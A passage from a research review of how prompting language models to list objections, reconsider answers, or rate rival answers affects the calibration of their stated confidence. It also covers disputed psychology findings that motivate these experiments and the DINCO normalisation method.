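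All of these studies measure how inevitable a past event seems, not whether someone's answer is right, so they cannot show whether calibration got better or worse. In an experiment that comes closer to measuring confidence, students listed 3 or 12 ways they might succeed or fail in an upcoming psychology exam, then judged their chances. Sanna and Schwarz (2004) summarise the result by saying that thinking of 12 ways to fail has the same effect as thinking of 3 ways to succeed.

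### Doubts about the evidence

Lawrence Sanna was the first author of every study in which asking for many alternatives backfired, and there are serious doubts about his work. Retraction Watch reports that he resigned from the University of Michigan in 2012 after the psychologist Uri Simonsohn presented evidence of odd statistical patterns in his papers. Its article *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna* (2013) concerns a paper on the same subject, feelings of ease in judgments of the past. According to the journal's notice, the paper's data were invalid and Sanna took sole responsibility.

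The hindsight papers described above are not among the retracted ones. But in *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (2021), a post on his blog Replication Index, the psychologist Uli Schimmack points out that all nine of Sanna's results in a large review of the field showed effects larger than one standard deviation, far more than other researchers typically find. Schimmack found no credible replications of these results. Norbert Schwarz, a co-author of the hindsight studies, replied that he had not been present when the experiments were run but had no reason to doubt the pattern, which fits many other studies. He added that effect sizes should vary by topic, and that people know little about the events used in hindsight experiments.

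The other studies are also disputed. The original, from 1991, found that people rated themselves less assertive after recalling twelve examples of their own assertive behaviour than after recalling six. *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* (Weingarten and Hutchinson, 2017) pooled 263 studies and found a medium-sized effect, which shrank by up to a third after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. How easy the recall felt explained only a third to a half of the effect. One rival explanation is that people who have to list many examples also think of more counterexamples.

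Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) reanalyses the same data. Seven results from samples of fewer than ten people had strongly influenced the estimate. When larger studies count for more, the corrected effect is practically zero. A replication with 1,323 people had also failed to find it.

Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer ran the most relevant test, because they measured confidence in an answer. Their participants acted as eyewitnesses and identified a suspect. In one study, 343 people gave either few or many reasons for their choice. In two more, participants recalled few or many occasions when their memory had been strong or weak. Neither task changed how confident they were. Groncki and colleagues then repeated the 1991 experiment with 661 people and found no effect. In three of the four studies, participants found the longer task harder but drew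 no conclusions from the difficulty. However, these participants gave reasons for their choice, and nobody has shown that objections would work the same way.

Another study suggests that the effect may depend on how much a person enjoys thinking hard. Walter and Cohen (2019), in *When less is more and more is less*, showed people a testimonial in favour of physician-assisted suicide and asked for two or seven counterarguments. Compared with those asked for two, people asked for seven ended up more favourable to it if they enjoyed thinking hard and less favourable if they did not. An average over everyone could therefore hide two opposite effects, but this split by personality also needs to be replicated before it can be used to defend the theory.

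### What carries over to a model

The simpler explanation from 1980, that overconfidence comes from neglecting contrary evidence, does not depend on feelings. If it is right, writing that evidence down could help a model as it helps a person. As with people, objections written before the answer can improve the answer itself, and a prompt that asks for points on both sides may produce objections too weak to matter. A model may also treat a request for objections as a hint to lower its stated confidence, as a volunteer may.

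The backfire differs because it depends on people feeling that the task is hard. Researchers could produce or remove it by having people frown or by giving them a reason to discount the difficulty, while the arguments stayed much the same. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each word of its tenth objection as for each word of its second, and nobody has established that it has anything like a feeling of effort. It could still detect a failed search from the text alone. In the first war experiment, students asked for ten alternatives produced 6.7 on average, and if a model asked for ten stopped at six, its text would show a similar shortfall.

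*Metacognitive Experiences and the Intricacies of Setting People Straight* (Schwarz, Sanna and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment in which some people wrote arguments and others only read them. The readers, who didn't have to think up the arguments, were swayed more by long lists than by short ones. A model that rereads its list before stating its confidence may be more like these readers. If so, ten objections should lower its confidence more than two, which is the opposite of what happened to the students who had to write them. Later sections describe experiments that vary the number of objections in models.

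## Experiments in which a model criticises its answer and rates it again

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this procedure. A model answers a question, writes out its reasoning and states its confidence. A new session of the same model, with no memory of the first, then reads that reasoning and states how confident it is that the answer is right. The second session is not allowed to change the answer, partly because earlier work had found that models waver between options when they are unsure. Accuracy therefore stays the same, and any change in calibration comes only from the confidence ratings.

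### A fresh session looks for flaws

In the second session, the model gets one of three prompts. A neutral prompt tells it to think about the reasoning and rate the answer. A flaw-finding prompt tells it to identify the flaws in the reasoning and then rate the answer. The third prompt also asks for flaws but hides the confidence stated in the first session.

Mei and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 criticise their answers and rate them again. These models date from early 2025 and have since been superseded. The questions came from SimpleQA (short, obscure facts), GPQA (graduate-level science with four options) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts). The table shows how ECE changed, averaged over the three models.

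| Prompt for the second session | SimpleQA | GPQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Worse | Better | Better |
| Find flaws | Better | Better | Better |
| Find flaws, earlier confidence hidden | Better | Better | Slightly worse |

Averaged across models, calibration improved most on SimpleQA with the two flaw-finding prompts. It improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened for Claude, especially on StrategyQA and SimpleQA. Claude became more confident when it reviewed its own reasoning. The share of its answers with 90% to 95% confidence nearly doubled, and almost every confidence level below 80% became rarer.

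Claude was the best calibrated of the three at the start, so its calibration had the least room to improve, but that doesn't explain why its confidence rose. Mei and colleagues suggest that the cause may be details of Claude that Anthropic has not published. The project page for *Reasoning about Uncertainty* instead gives "unnecessary conservatism" as the cause, which can't be right if Claude became more overconfident, as the same page reports.

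The gains on SimpleQA are weaker evidence than they look, because all the models got less than 40% of the questions right while their confidence was usually above 85%. Lowering confidence uniformly would therefore reduce ECE on its own. Scale, an AI data company, makes the same point about Humanity's Last Exam, another test on which most models score low. On StrategyQA, where the models were right much more often, the most critical prompt made calibration slightly worse. A general loss of confidence would produce this pattern, but informative objections could too. AUROC would help distinguish these explanations, but Mei and colleagues measured only calibration error and accuracy.

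### What the reviews objected to

Mei and colleagues print some of the reviews in full, which gives examples of the objections. The table shows the stated confidence, in percent, for seven model-question pairs.

| Question and model | First session | Neutral | Find flaws | Find flaws, number hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, o3-mini (wrong) | 95 | 95 | 75 | 80 |
| Chemistry, Claude (wrong) | 90 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
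| Chemistry, DeepSeek R1 (wrong) | 95 | 95 | 95 | 90 |
| Is Sirius in an animal constellation? o3-mini (right) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sirius, Claude (right) | 95 | 95 | 95 | 100 |
| Sirius, DeepSeek R1 (right) | 95 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| Date of a minister's announcement, Claude (wrong) | 40 | 30 | 25 | 10 |

The chemistry question requires identifying the products of two reactions. All three models made the same mistake about the second product. They inferred that it must be "hexahydro" because the starting material has "hexahydro" in its name and the reaction doesn't change the number of double bonds. The correct option has "tetrahydro" instead. The prefix counts the hydrogens added to a parent ring system, and the two compounds are named after different parents, so the prefix can change even though the number of double bonds doesn't.

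None of the nine reviews caught this mistake. Claude reported no significant flaws under either flaw-finding prompt and raised its confidence rating. o3-mini lowered its rating, but it objected only that the reasoning skipped steps and lacked detail, which would apply just as well to a correct answer. One of DeepSeek's reviews found a real error, about which hydrogen atom the reagent removes, and rightly added that this didn't affect the answer. The reviewing session relied on the same false rule as the session that answered, which is the kind of shared blind spot that theory predicts.

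The question about the minister shows that a model reviewing how well supported its reasoning looks can mark down an admitted guess but not a detailed false memory. Claude guessed March 2019, when the correct date was June 2019, and in its reviews it objected that it had cited no specific source. This objection could be informative, because models are probably wrong more often when they guess than when they remember. But DeepSeek R1 stated 95% confidence that the announcement came at a particular meeting in December 2018, and mentioned official sources without naming any. When it reviewed this answer under the neutral prompt, it counted those details as strong support and kept its confidence at 95%.

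The prompt that hides the earlier confidence may also have hidden some answers. Claude's review under that prompt, which gave 10%, criticised the first session for not naming a month and year in the required format. The first session had named them, but on the same line as its confidence, and hiding the number seems to have removed the whole line. In reviewing the Sirius question, DeepSeek also had to infer the answer. Some of the extra caution under this prompt may therefore come from a missing answer.

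### Thinking for longer is not the same as looking for flaws

Writing objections makes a model generate more text, so the benefit might come from extra reasoning of any kind. Mei and colleagues tested the effect of extra reasoning separately by having o3-mini and Claude answer with low, medium or high amounts of it. On GPQA, going from low to high reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5 points. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only a little and ECE rose by much more.

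On questions that the models got wrong at every level of reasoning, ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude between low and high reasoning. Because accuracy on these questions is zero, ECE equals the average stated confidence. More reasoning therefore raised o3-mini's stated confidence in wrong answers, whereas asking it to find flaws lowered its confidence in general. So extra text alone does not explain the effect of the flaw-finding prompts on o3-mini.

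### Caution without any objections

Asking a model to "identify the flaws" in its answer implies that there are flaws. The model may lower its stated confidence in response to this hint, as the volunteers in the 1980 experiment may have done. Researchers can measure the effect of the hint by asking the model to be cautious without asking it for objections.

In *Calibrating LLM Confidence with Semantic Steering*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025) used prompts to steer the confidence of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B. Their strongest prompt told the model to be very cautious and to "tend to give low confidence on almost all of the answers". The table shows the changes from an ordinary prompt in percentage points, apparently for GPT-3.5.

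| Questions | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | −14.7 | −9.3 | −0.6 |
| Business ethics | −20.5 | −17.3 | +11.6 |
| Law | −17.7 | −15.6 | −1.5 |
| Counting objects | −16.9 | −15.1 | +28.6 |
| StrategyQA | −16.9 | −13.2 | +1.6 |
| Dates | −25.3 | −26.7 | +0.1 |
| School arithmetic | −26.0 | −22.7 | +3.7 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 9 to 27 points on all seven sets of questions, even though the model had not looked for flaws in its answers. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct from incorrect answers, changed by less than four points on five of them. Most of the improvement therefore came from a nearly uniform shift in confidence, which recalibration could also have produced.

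Counting objects is an exception. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-3.5's AUROC on these questions was very close to 0.5, presumably because it gave nearly every answer the same very high confidence. An instruction to be cautious broke those ties and revealed differences in confidence that the ordinary prompt had not brought out. A higher AUROC after a round of objections therefore doesn't prove that the objections caused the improvement. The comparison needs a control group that gets only the instruction to be cautious.

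The strength of the instruction also matters. A prompt that said only to be cautious lowered average confidence by less than two points on every set of questions, and a prompt to be confident also lowered it slightly. Zhou and colleagues think an earlier study concluded that instructions hardly affect stated confidence because it used only mild wording.

Their own method asks each question under five prompts, from very cautious to very confident. It multiplies the average confidence by the share of answers that agree and by a factor that falls when the five confidences vary widely:

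final confidence = μ × (share of answers that agree) × 1/(1 + σ/μ)

Here μ is the average of the five confidences and σ is their standard deviation. On five sets of questions, this gave GPT-3.5 an average ECE of 0.117 and an AUROC of 0.754. A baseline that sampled five answers and used their agreement had an ECE of 0.187 and an AUROC of 0.730. Asking once gave an AUROC of 0.564, so repeated sampling alone achieved most of the improvement in AUROC.

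### Five rounds of self-critique

In *CritiCal*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed a model its first answer and every later revision, and asked it to consider ambiguities, logical steps and anything it had overlooked. The model then answered again, possibly differently, and stated a new confidence. They repeated this five times with four open models, two of them trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning, on six sets of questions.

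Averaged over the models, self-critique made calibration worse on factual questions, raising ECE and lowering AUROC. Both measures improved slightly on mathematics problems. Accuracy did not improve noticeably on any of the tasks.

The direction of the change also differed between models. On all the benchmarks that Zong and colleagues plot, Llama's confidence fell and Qwen's rose. Confidence mostly stayed the same in the two models trained on DeepSeek's reasoning. If objections mainly reflected the quality of an answer, the direction would probably depend more on the questions. Zong and colleagues conclude that repeated self-critique amplifies each model's existing tendencies.

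They also give figures for two models with seven billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 and the version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning (R1-Qwen below). The "trained" columns show results after training with CritiCal, a method described after the table.

| Model and questions | ECE at first | After self-critique | Trained | AUROC at first | After self-critique | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
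| Qwen, ComparisonQA | 0.195 | 0.238 | 0.194 | 0.628 | 0.630 | 0.630 |
| Qwen, StrategyQA | 0.226 | 0.238 | 0.179 | 0.612 | 0.603 | 0.644 |
| Qwen, MATH-Perturb | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.588 | 0.571 | 0.578 | 0.593 |
| R1-Qwen, ComparisonQA | 0.326 | 0.327 | 0.333 | 0.598 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| R1-Qwen, StrategyQA | 0.261 | 0.278 | 0.176 | 0.559 | 0.541 | 0.630 |
| R1-Qwen, MATH-Perturb | 0.480 | 0.516 | 0.432 | 0.274 | 0.271 | 0.328 |

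Qwen's result on ComparisonQA, a set of multiple-choice factual questions, is the clearest example of a uniform shift in the wrong direction. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 4.3 percentage points, while AUROC stayed the same. Accuracy fell by 1.3 points, so if nearly all of the calibration error was overconfidence, the other 3 points of the rise in ECE came from Qwen stating higher confidence.

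The slight gains in mathematics do not appear in these two models, and R1-Qwen's ECE on MATH-Perturb got worse. Its AUROC there was 0.274, which means it was usually more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. It was right on 65% of the problems, so overconfidence alone could give an ECE of at most 0.35. An ECE of 0.480 requires very low confidence on many right answers, and the software may have misread some of the numbers. Those rows are best left out of any argument about self-critique. The accuracy figures also imply that StrategyQA and MATH-Perturb had test sets of only about 230 questions, which gives an AUROC a standard error of about 0.04, so most of the changes after self-critique could be due to chance.

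CritiCal replaces the model's own criticism with criticism from a stronger model. Given the correct solution, GPT-4o writes a critique of the smaller model's confidence, saying whether it is too high or too low and why. The smaller model then trains on critiques for 2,000 questions. The training helped most on StrategyQA, where R1-Qwen's ECE fell from 0.261 to 0.176 and its AUROC rose from 0.559 to 0.630. It had almost no effect on ComparisonQA, where answers depend on a single fact and leave little reasoning to criticise.

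Some of that gain comes from knowing which answers were right. Zong and colleagues also trained Qwen to state 80% on answers it had got right and 20% on those it had got wrong. On StrategyQA this gave an ECE of 0.193 and an AUROC of 0.629, nearly as good as the 0.179 and 0.644 it got with critiques. The critiques had a clearer advantage on new kinds of question. When Qwen was trained on StrategyQA and tested on MATH-Perturb, its ECE was 0.571 with critiques and 0.625 with the fixed percentages. Both methods need an answer key, so recalibration is a closer comparison for them than asking a model to criticise itself.

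### Why the two experiments disagree

Mei and colleagues found their biggest gains on short factual questions, but Zong and colleagues found harm on factual questions, so the kind of task can't explain the different results. Accuracy might explain them, because models got most SimpleQA answers wrong, while Qwen got about 70% of ComparisonQA right. The same drop in confidence helps much more when most answers are wrong.

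Wording probably explains part of it. Zong and colleagues never directly ask for flaws, so their prompt is closer to the other experiment's neutral prompt, which also made models more overconfident and worsened calibration on SimpleQA. Models asked to recheck an answer, without being told to find fault, seem often to endorse it again. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more confident even when told to find flaws, so wording can't explain all of it.

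A fresh session might be more critical than one that sees its earlier answers, particularly when the prompt attributes the reasoning to a "first model". Nobody has isolated this effect, because the two experiments also used different models, prompts and questions. Claude's result does show that a fresh session is not enough by itself. Mei and colleagues directly tested hiding the earlier confidence rating and found that it made models more conservative, but the answers went missing along with the rating, so the size of that effect is uncertain.

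The explanation that best fits both experiments is that each model has its own tendency to raise or lower its confidence when asked to review an answer, and the effect on calibration depends on where its confidence started. o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen were all overconfident at first. o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 lowered their confidence, which improved their ECE, while Qwen raised its confidence, which worsened its ECE. This explanation does not require that any objection identified a wrong answer. It is still a guess for the models Mei and colleagues tested, because they did not measure AUROC, which might have risen.

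### What a model's refusal to change its answer is worth

Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, provide better evidence that a model's second look at its answer can help show whether the answer is correct. They asked three models from 2024 to answer a question and then told them, "Please think again carefully." The models did not have to list objections, but whether they kept their answer is a crude indication of whether they found problems with it.

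This lets us estimate the two probabilities from the theory section, where a is the share of right answers that a model keeps and b is the share of wrong answers that it keeps. The questions were 187 judgements about causes and 250 about whether an argument is logically valid. The last column gives the AUROC when keeping or changing an answer is used as a confidence signal with two levels, which is (1 + a − b)/2.

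| Task and model | Right answers kept (a) | Wrong answers kept (b) | Accuracy at first | Accuracy of kept answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes, GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.77 | 67% | 70% | 0.55 |
| Causes, GPT-4-turbo | 0.49 | 0.14 | 70% | 89% | 0.68 |
| Causes, Mistral Large 2 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 68% | 100% | 0.60 |
| Logic, GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.70 | 62% | 68% | 0.59 |
| Logic, GPT-4-turbo | 0.17 | 0.02 | 66% | 93% | 0.58 |
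| Logic, Mistral Large 2 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 68% | 80% | 0.51 |

a is larger than b in every row, although the difference could be due to chance for GPT-4o on causes and Mistral on logic. Confidence in an answer should therefore usually rise when the model sticks to it. For GPT-4-turbo on the logic questions, it should rise from 66% to 93%. Whether the model sticks to its answer is a more useful signal than its stated confidence, since GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo both stated 100% for every answer on the logic questions, which gives an AUROC of 0.5.

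GPT-4-turbo kept only 12% of its answers on logic tasks. It changed 98% of its wrong answers, but also 83% of its right ones. Asking it to reconsider only its wrong answers would therefore have made it look very good at correcting itself. Its accuracy fell from 66% to 45%, and Mistral's fell from 68% to 33%. A changed answer is a reason for doubt, but on these tasks the new answer was usually worse than the old one.

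How often models changed their answers also depended heavily on the prompt. On the questions about causes, Mistral kept 13% of its answers after the simple prompt, but 98% when it had just stated its confidence and was told that double-checking was routine. So a and b depend on the prompt as well as the model, and values measured with one wording may not hold for another. Because the second version differed in two ways, the comparison doesn't show that stating confidence alone makes a model keep its answer.

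Pawitan and Holmes also asked the models for their confidence again after the second answer to the questions about causes. GPT-4-turbo's confidence became a better guide to whether its answers were right, though its accuracy fell. At first, 72% of its answers with a confidence of at least 95% were right, compared with 71% of the others. After rethinking, the figures were 68% and 45%. GPT-4o mainly became more confident. It gave a confidence of at least 95% on 40% of its first answers and 66% of its second ones, while its accuracy stayed at 67%.

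### Objections without scores

In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) turns advice from psychologists into a prompt. Hills gave ChatGPT-4o three requests in July 2025 and followed each reply with "could you be wrong?" Hills ran each test more than ten times with similar results, and Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 gave comparable replies.

One request was to assign words such as "home" and "salary" to either Sara or John. ChatGPT gave the domestic words to Sara and the professional ones to John, then acknowledged after the prompt that it had followed gender stereotypes. Another was a medical question about a disorder of the Glianorex, an organ researchers had invented to test whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge. ChatGPT chose an answer, then noted after the prompt that the disorder appeared to be fictional. In the last test, it described the "too much choice"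 effect, in which people with more options find it harder to choose. Its first answer left out the dispute over whether the effect exists, which it added after the prompt. A review of 50 experiments had found an average effect close to zero.

These objections are specific. A model is much more likely to object that "this disease appears to be fictional" when the disease is fictional than when it is real, so the objection should greatly lower its confidence. The demonstrations therefore show that a model can have information that counts against its answer and leave it out until asked, which is a precondition for self-criticism to work.

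Hills's demonstrations can't show how often self-criticism works, because Hills chose requests where the first reply was already known to be biased, mistaken or incomplete, leaving no correct replies for comparison. ChatGPT began its answers about the names and the disorder with "Yes, I could be wrong", and it might well say the same about a correct sum. Hills did try a second invented disease, which ChatGPT recognised as fictional, but this only adds another case where the objection was right. Hills did not test a real but very rare disease. If ChatGPT also called that one fictional, its objections to the invented diseases would be much less useful. The demonstrations also can't measure calibration, because Hills reports neither accuracy scores nor stated confidence.

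### Does a short list of objections raise confidence?

None of these experiments varied how many objections a model had to give, or compared the number it found with its confidence or with whether its answer was right. They therefore did not test whether models show the effect found in people, who were less persuaded by the alternatives when asked for ten than when asked for two.

The closest evidence comes from those of Mei and colleagues' second sessions in which the model found no significant flaws. Claude's confidence rose from 90% to 95% on the chemistry question and from 95% to 100% on the Sirius question. DeepSeek R1 gave the lack of flaws as its reason for being 100% confident about Sirius. Models can evidently treat finding no flaws as support for an answer, but here they did so for a wrong answer as well as right ones. These few printed examples can't show how common this is.

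Hills gives a reason to be wary of counting the criticisms a model lists. When ChatGPT criticised its own answer to a moral dilemma, it first listed familiar biases. It mentioned the most important objection, omission bias, only after repeated prompting. Omission bias is the preference for harm through inaction over harm through action, and researchers had found it with that dilemma. ChatGPT kept adding to the list as long as the user kept asking, so the list's length depended partly on the user's persistence.

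Researchers could easily test this directly by asking separate sessions for one, three or ten objections to the same answer, and letting another group stop when it had no more. One further group would only rate its answer again, and another would only be told to be cautious. Researchers would then grade the answers and compare AUROC across the groups. If confidence fell as more objections were requested but AUROC stayed the same, the model would be responding to the request. In the group that could stop freely, they would also check whether answers with fewer objections were right more often.

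## Experiments in which a model considers rival answers

The objections described so far are reasons why an answer may be wrong. A model can also object to its answer by proposing a different one. Researchers can then check the model's confidence without an answer key, because the probabilities of two answers that can't both be right can't add up to more than 100%. If a model gives 80% to each, at least one of those numbers is too high.

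### Several guesses in one reply

Tian and colleagues tried a simple version in 2023, citing the psychologists' advice to consider the opposite. Their prompt asks for the model's k best guesses and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that each is correct. The guess the model rates most probable counts as its answer, and that probability as its confidence. They compared prompts asking for one, two and four guesses on five models that are now outdated. The table shows results for school science questions. The last two columns give the Brier score after temperature scaling, a simple form of recalibration.

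| Model | ECE, 1 guess | ECE, 2 guesses | ECE, 4 guesses | Recalibrated Brier, 1 guess | Recalibrated Brier, 4 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.234 | 0.132 | 0.065 | 0.214 | 0.209 |
| GPT-4 | 0.201 | 0.140 | 0.056 | 0.165 | 0.185 |
| Claude 1 | 0.265 | 0.207 | 0.151 | 0.247 | 0.226 |
| Claude 2 | 0.204 | 0.134 | 0.048 | 0.201 | 0.216 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.196 | 0.153 | 0.105 | 0.239 | 0.229 |

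Asking for four guesses greatly lowered ECE for every model. But after recalibration, four guesses gave a slightly better Brier score for three models and a worse one for GPT-4 and Claude 2. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from a general reduction in confidence, which a formula could also produce. On trivia, ECE was already below 0.08 and changed little. On questions about popular misconceptions, four guesses lowered ECE for all five models, but it stayed between 0.20 and 0.37.

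The prompt asks for a probability right after each guess, so a model rates its first guess before it has written any rivals. It may state a lower probability just to leave room for the others. In another version, the model listed all its guesses before rating them. ChatGPT's ECE on the science questions was 0.130 with four guesses in that version, twice the 0.065 it got when it rated each guess as it went, so the improvement evidently did not come from writing out the rivals before rating them.

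### A case for every option

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Think Twice Before Assure*, suspected that a model's trust in its first answer also distorts its ratings of the other guesses, so they made it argue for every option before rating any. For each option, including the wrong ones, the first prompt gives the question and all the options, tells the model that this option is the answer, and asks it to "generate an explanation to try to justify the answer judgment". The second prompt contains all the justifications and asks for guesses with probabilities, as in the 2023 method. The model responds to it twice, with the justifications in opposite orders, and the method averages the two probabilities for the model's original answer. Accuracy stays the same because that answer doesn't change.

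They tested GPT-3.5, another older model, on 300 examples from each of six datasets. For IMDB and Flipkart, the model judges whether a film or product review is positive, and for SNLI and HANS, whether one sentence follows from another. CommonsenseQA and PIQA test everyday knowledge. The table gives AUROC. "Reworded prompts" is an older method that averages over five versions of the several-guesses prompt, without justifications.

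| Dataset | Several guesses | Case for every option | Same, in one order only | Ordinary reasoning instead | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.828 | 0.879 | 0.759 | 0.724 | 0.877 |
| Flipkart | 0.793 | 0.813 | 0.717 | 0.766 | 0.764 |
| SNLI | 0.636 | 0.779 | 0.706 | 0.671 | 0.690 |
| HANS | 0.533 | 0.699 | 0.607 | 0.537 | 0.719 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.694 | 0.835 | 0.803 | 0.787 | 0.787 |
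| PIQA | 0.768 | 0.834 | 0.804 | 0.813 | 0.879 |

Having the model argue for every option raised AUROC on all six datasets, from an average of 0.71 to 0.81. A uniform shift in confidence could not produce this gain. But much of it came from averaging two ratings, made with the justifications in different orders. With only one order, the average AUROC was 0.73, and on both sets of reviews the method did worse than asking for guesses. Reworded prompts without justifications reached 0.79.

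The column for ordinary reasoning gives better evidence that arguing for rival answers matters. There the model reasoned to an answer several times instead of arguing for each option, and the average fell to 0.72. Ordinary explanations presumably keep supporting the answer the model already favours, so they add little information about the alternatives.

One of the printed examples asks how to repair a torn shirt. The options are to pull the fabric together and sew it, or to turn the shirt inside out first, which is correct. GPT-3.5 chose the first option with a confidence of 0.7. After it was given the case for its own choice and then the case for the rival, its confidence in that choice was 0.6. With the two texts in the opposite order, it was 0.3, for an average of 0.45. In the other printed example, about removing dog hair from a sofa, GPT-3.5 also preferred whichever option had its case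 first. If a model's choice changes with the order of the arguments, the choice is probably unreliable, and averaging across both orders lowers the confidence.

Li and colleagues tried stronger models only on the product reviews. AUROC rose from 0.811 to 0.833 for GLM-4, a Chinese model, but only from 0.808 to 0.810 for GPT-4. All six datasets also come with two to five fixed options. (A later section covers what happens when a model reads an argument for an option that researchers know to be wrong.)

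### High confidence in incompatible answers

Wang and Stengel-Eskin published a method called DINCO (Distractor-Normalized Coherence) in 2025 and presented it at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. They have a model rate each answer in a separate prompt that does not mention the rival answers, or "distractors". They use separate prompts because a model that rates several guesses in one reply can make the numbers add up to 1 by simple arithmetic, whether or not it knows anything about the question.

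The paper starts from a weakness it calls suggestibility: a model that knows little about a subject tends to accept whichever claim it is shown. If it doesn't know who the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan is, it may give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. This isn't entirely irrational, since someone making a claim is some evidence for it, but the same reasoning would support any year that someone suggested.

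In one real example, GPT-4.1 was asked how many years a certain Mufti of Tunisia served. The right answer is three, but it answered two with 100% confidence. When asked separately about nine other numbers of years, it gave 100% to seven of them and 80% to the other two. Its confidence in its own answer was uninformative by itself, but its high confidence in the alternatives showed that it couldn't identify the right answer.

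High total confidence across rival answers is only useful if it happens more with wrong answers than with right ones. Wang and Stengel-Eskin set out three possible results in advance. If models are suggestible when they lack knowledge, the total should be higher on questions they get wrong. If they recognise their ignorance, the total should be near 1 on questions they get right and near 0 on those they get wrong. If their errors are firm false beliefs, the total should be about the same for both.

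In the test described earlier, in which Qwen3-8B rated ten answers to each trivia question, the mean and median totals of its ratings were higher on the questions it got wrong, as suggestibility predicts. The pattern was the same for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA and for claims in biographies. But the totals for right and wrong answers overlapped considerably. Some wrong answers had totals near 0, so Qwen3-8B sometimes rejected all ten answers. Many right answers had totals above 1, which can happen when a model guesses correctly but still finds other answers plausible.

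*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found the same inconsistency when all the options were known. Six open models separately rated their confidence in each of four exam options. Only one option was right, so the ratings should have added up to 100%. When the prompt presented each option as the user's, the average total was between about 135% and 243%, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence. The range rose to between about 198% and 315% when the prompt presented each option as the model's own answer. GPT-5.2 had the same bias, stating 11 points more confidence in options presented as its own.

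Presenting the option as the user's also lowered ECE. But three quarters of the rated options were wrong, so almost any reduction in confidence would have lowered it, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues saw no clear difference between right and wrong options. They did not report AUROC. The bias still matters for experiments on self-criticism, because a model may state higher confidence in its answer when the prompt presents it as the model's own earlier reply than when the prompt attributes it to somebody else.

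### Dividing by the total

DINCO assumes that showing a model a claim multiplies the model's underlying confidence in it by some factor, and that this factor is about the same for all answers to one question. The underlying confidences should add up to 1, so the sum of the stated confidences estimates the factor. Dividing each stated confidence by that sum should remove the inflation.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin first generate rival answers that are plausible to the model. Where the software allows it, they use beam search, which follows several probable wordings at once and returns distinct, likely answers. For closed models for which some token probabilities are available, they keep the beginning of the model's answer, replace the next token with another likely one, and ask the model to complete the answer. If only text is available, they ask the model for a list of candidate answers. For a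 claim in a biography, they ask for a plausible but false version.

The model then rates its answer and each rival separately. Some rivals may be rewordings of one another, and some may be compatible with the answer, so a small language model trained to compare statements supplies two weights. The uniqueness weight u is lower when other rivals imply the same thing, so that two equivalent rivals count half each. The contradiction weight d is the estimated probability that the rival and the answer contradict each other. If c₀ is the confidence in the answer and cᵢ the confidence in rival i, then:

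corrected confidence = c₀ / max(1, c₀ + Σ cᵢ · uᵢ · dᵢ)

Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to its answer and 0.6 and 0.5 to two fully weighted rivals. The total is 2.0, so the corrected confidence is 0.9/2.0 = 0.45. DINCO then averages this with the share of repeated answers that match the original. If half match, the final confidence is (0.45 + 0.5)/2 = 0.475.

The weights have a large effect in practice. Given a trivia question about what a character in the film *The Living Daylights* kept in her cello case, Qwen3-8B answered "a gun" with a confidence of 1.00. The table shows five of the nine rival answers.

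| Rival | Confidence | Uniqueness weight | Contradiction weight | Added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bomb | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A jar of pickles | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| A jar of pickled gherkins | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| A secret weapon | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A pair of binoculars | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The pickles and the gherkins together count as roughly one rival, and "a secret weapon" hardly counts, because a gun could be a secret weapon. With the other four rivals, the total is 5.91, and confidence in "a gun" falls from 1.00 to 0.17. The official answer is "a machine gun", so the model was arguably right. Low confidence is still reasonable, because the model would have accepted a bomb or a jar of pickles just as readily.

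On Qwen3-8B's trivia answers, removing the weights raised the ECE of the divided confidence from 0.171 to 0.358 and lowered its AUROC from 0.853 to 0.778. Adding up rivals without weighting them gave worse results than not dividing at all (ECE 0.240, AUROC 0.817), for much the same reason that counting objections is a poor guide to correctness.

The divisor is never below 1, so dividing by it lowers confidence or, if no plausible rivals are found, leaves it unchanged. The method therefore suits models that are overconfident to begin with. Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family, was less overconfident on the trivia questions, and dividing by the total raised its ECE from 0.153 to 0.194, presumably because the correction went too far. Its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.862 to 0.880, so recalibration could have fixed the overcorrection.

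### How much the rivals add

The next table shows how well four small open models' stated confidence tracked correctness on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC.

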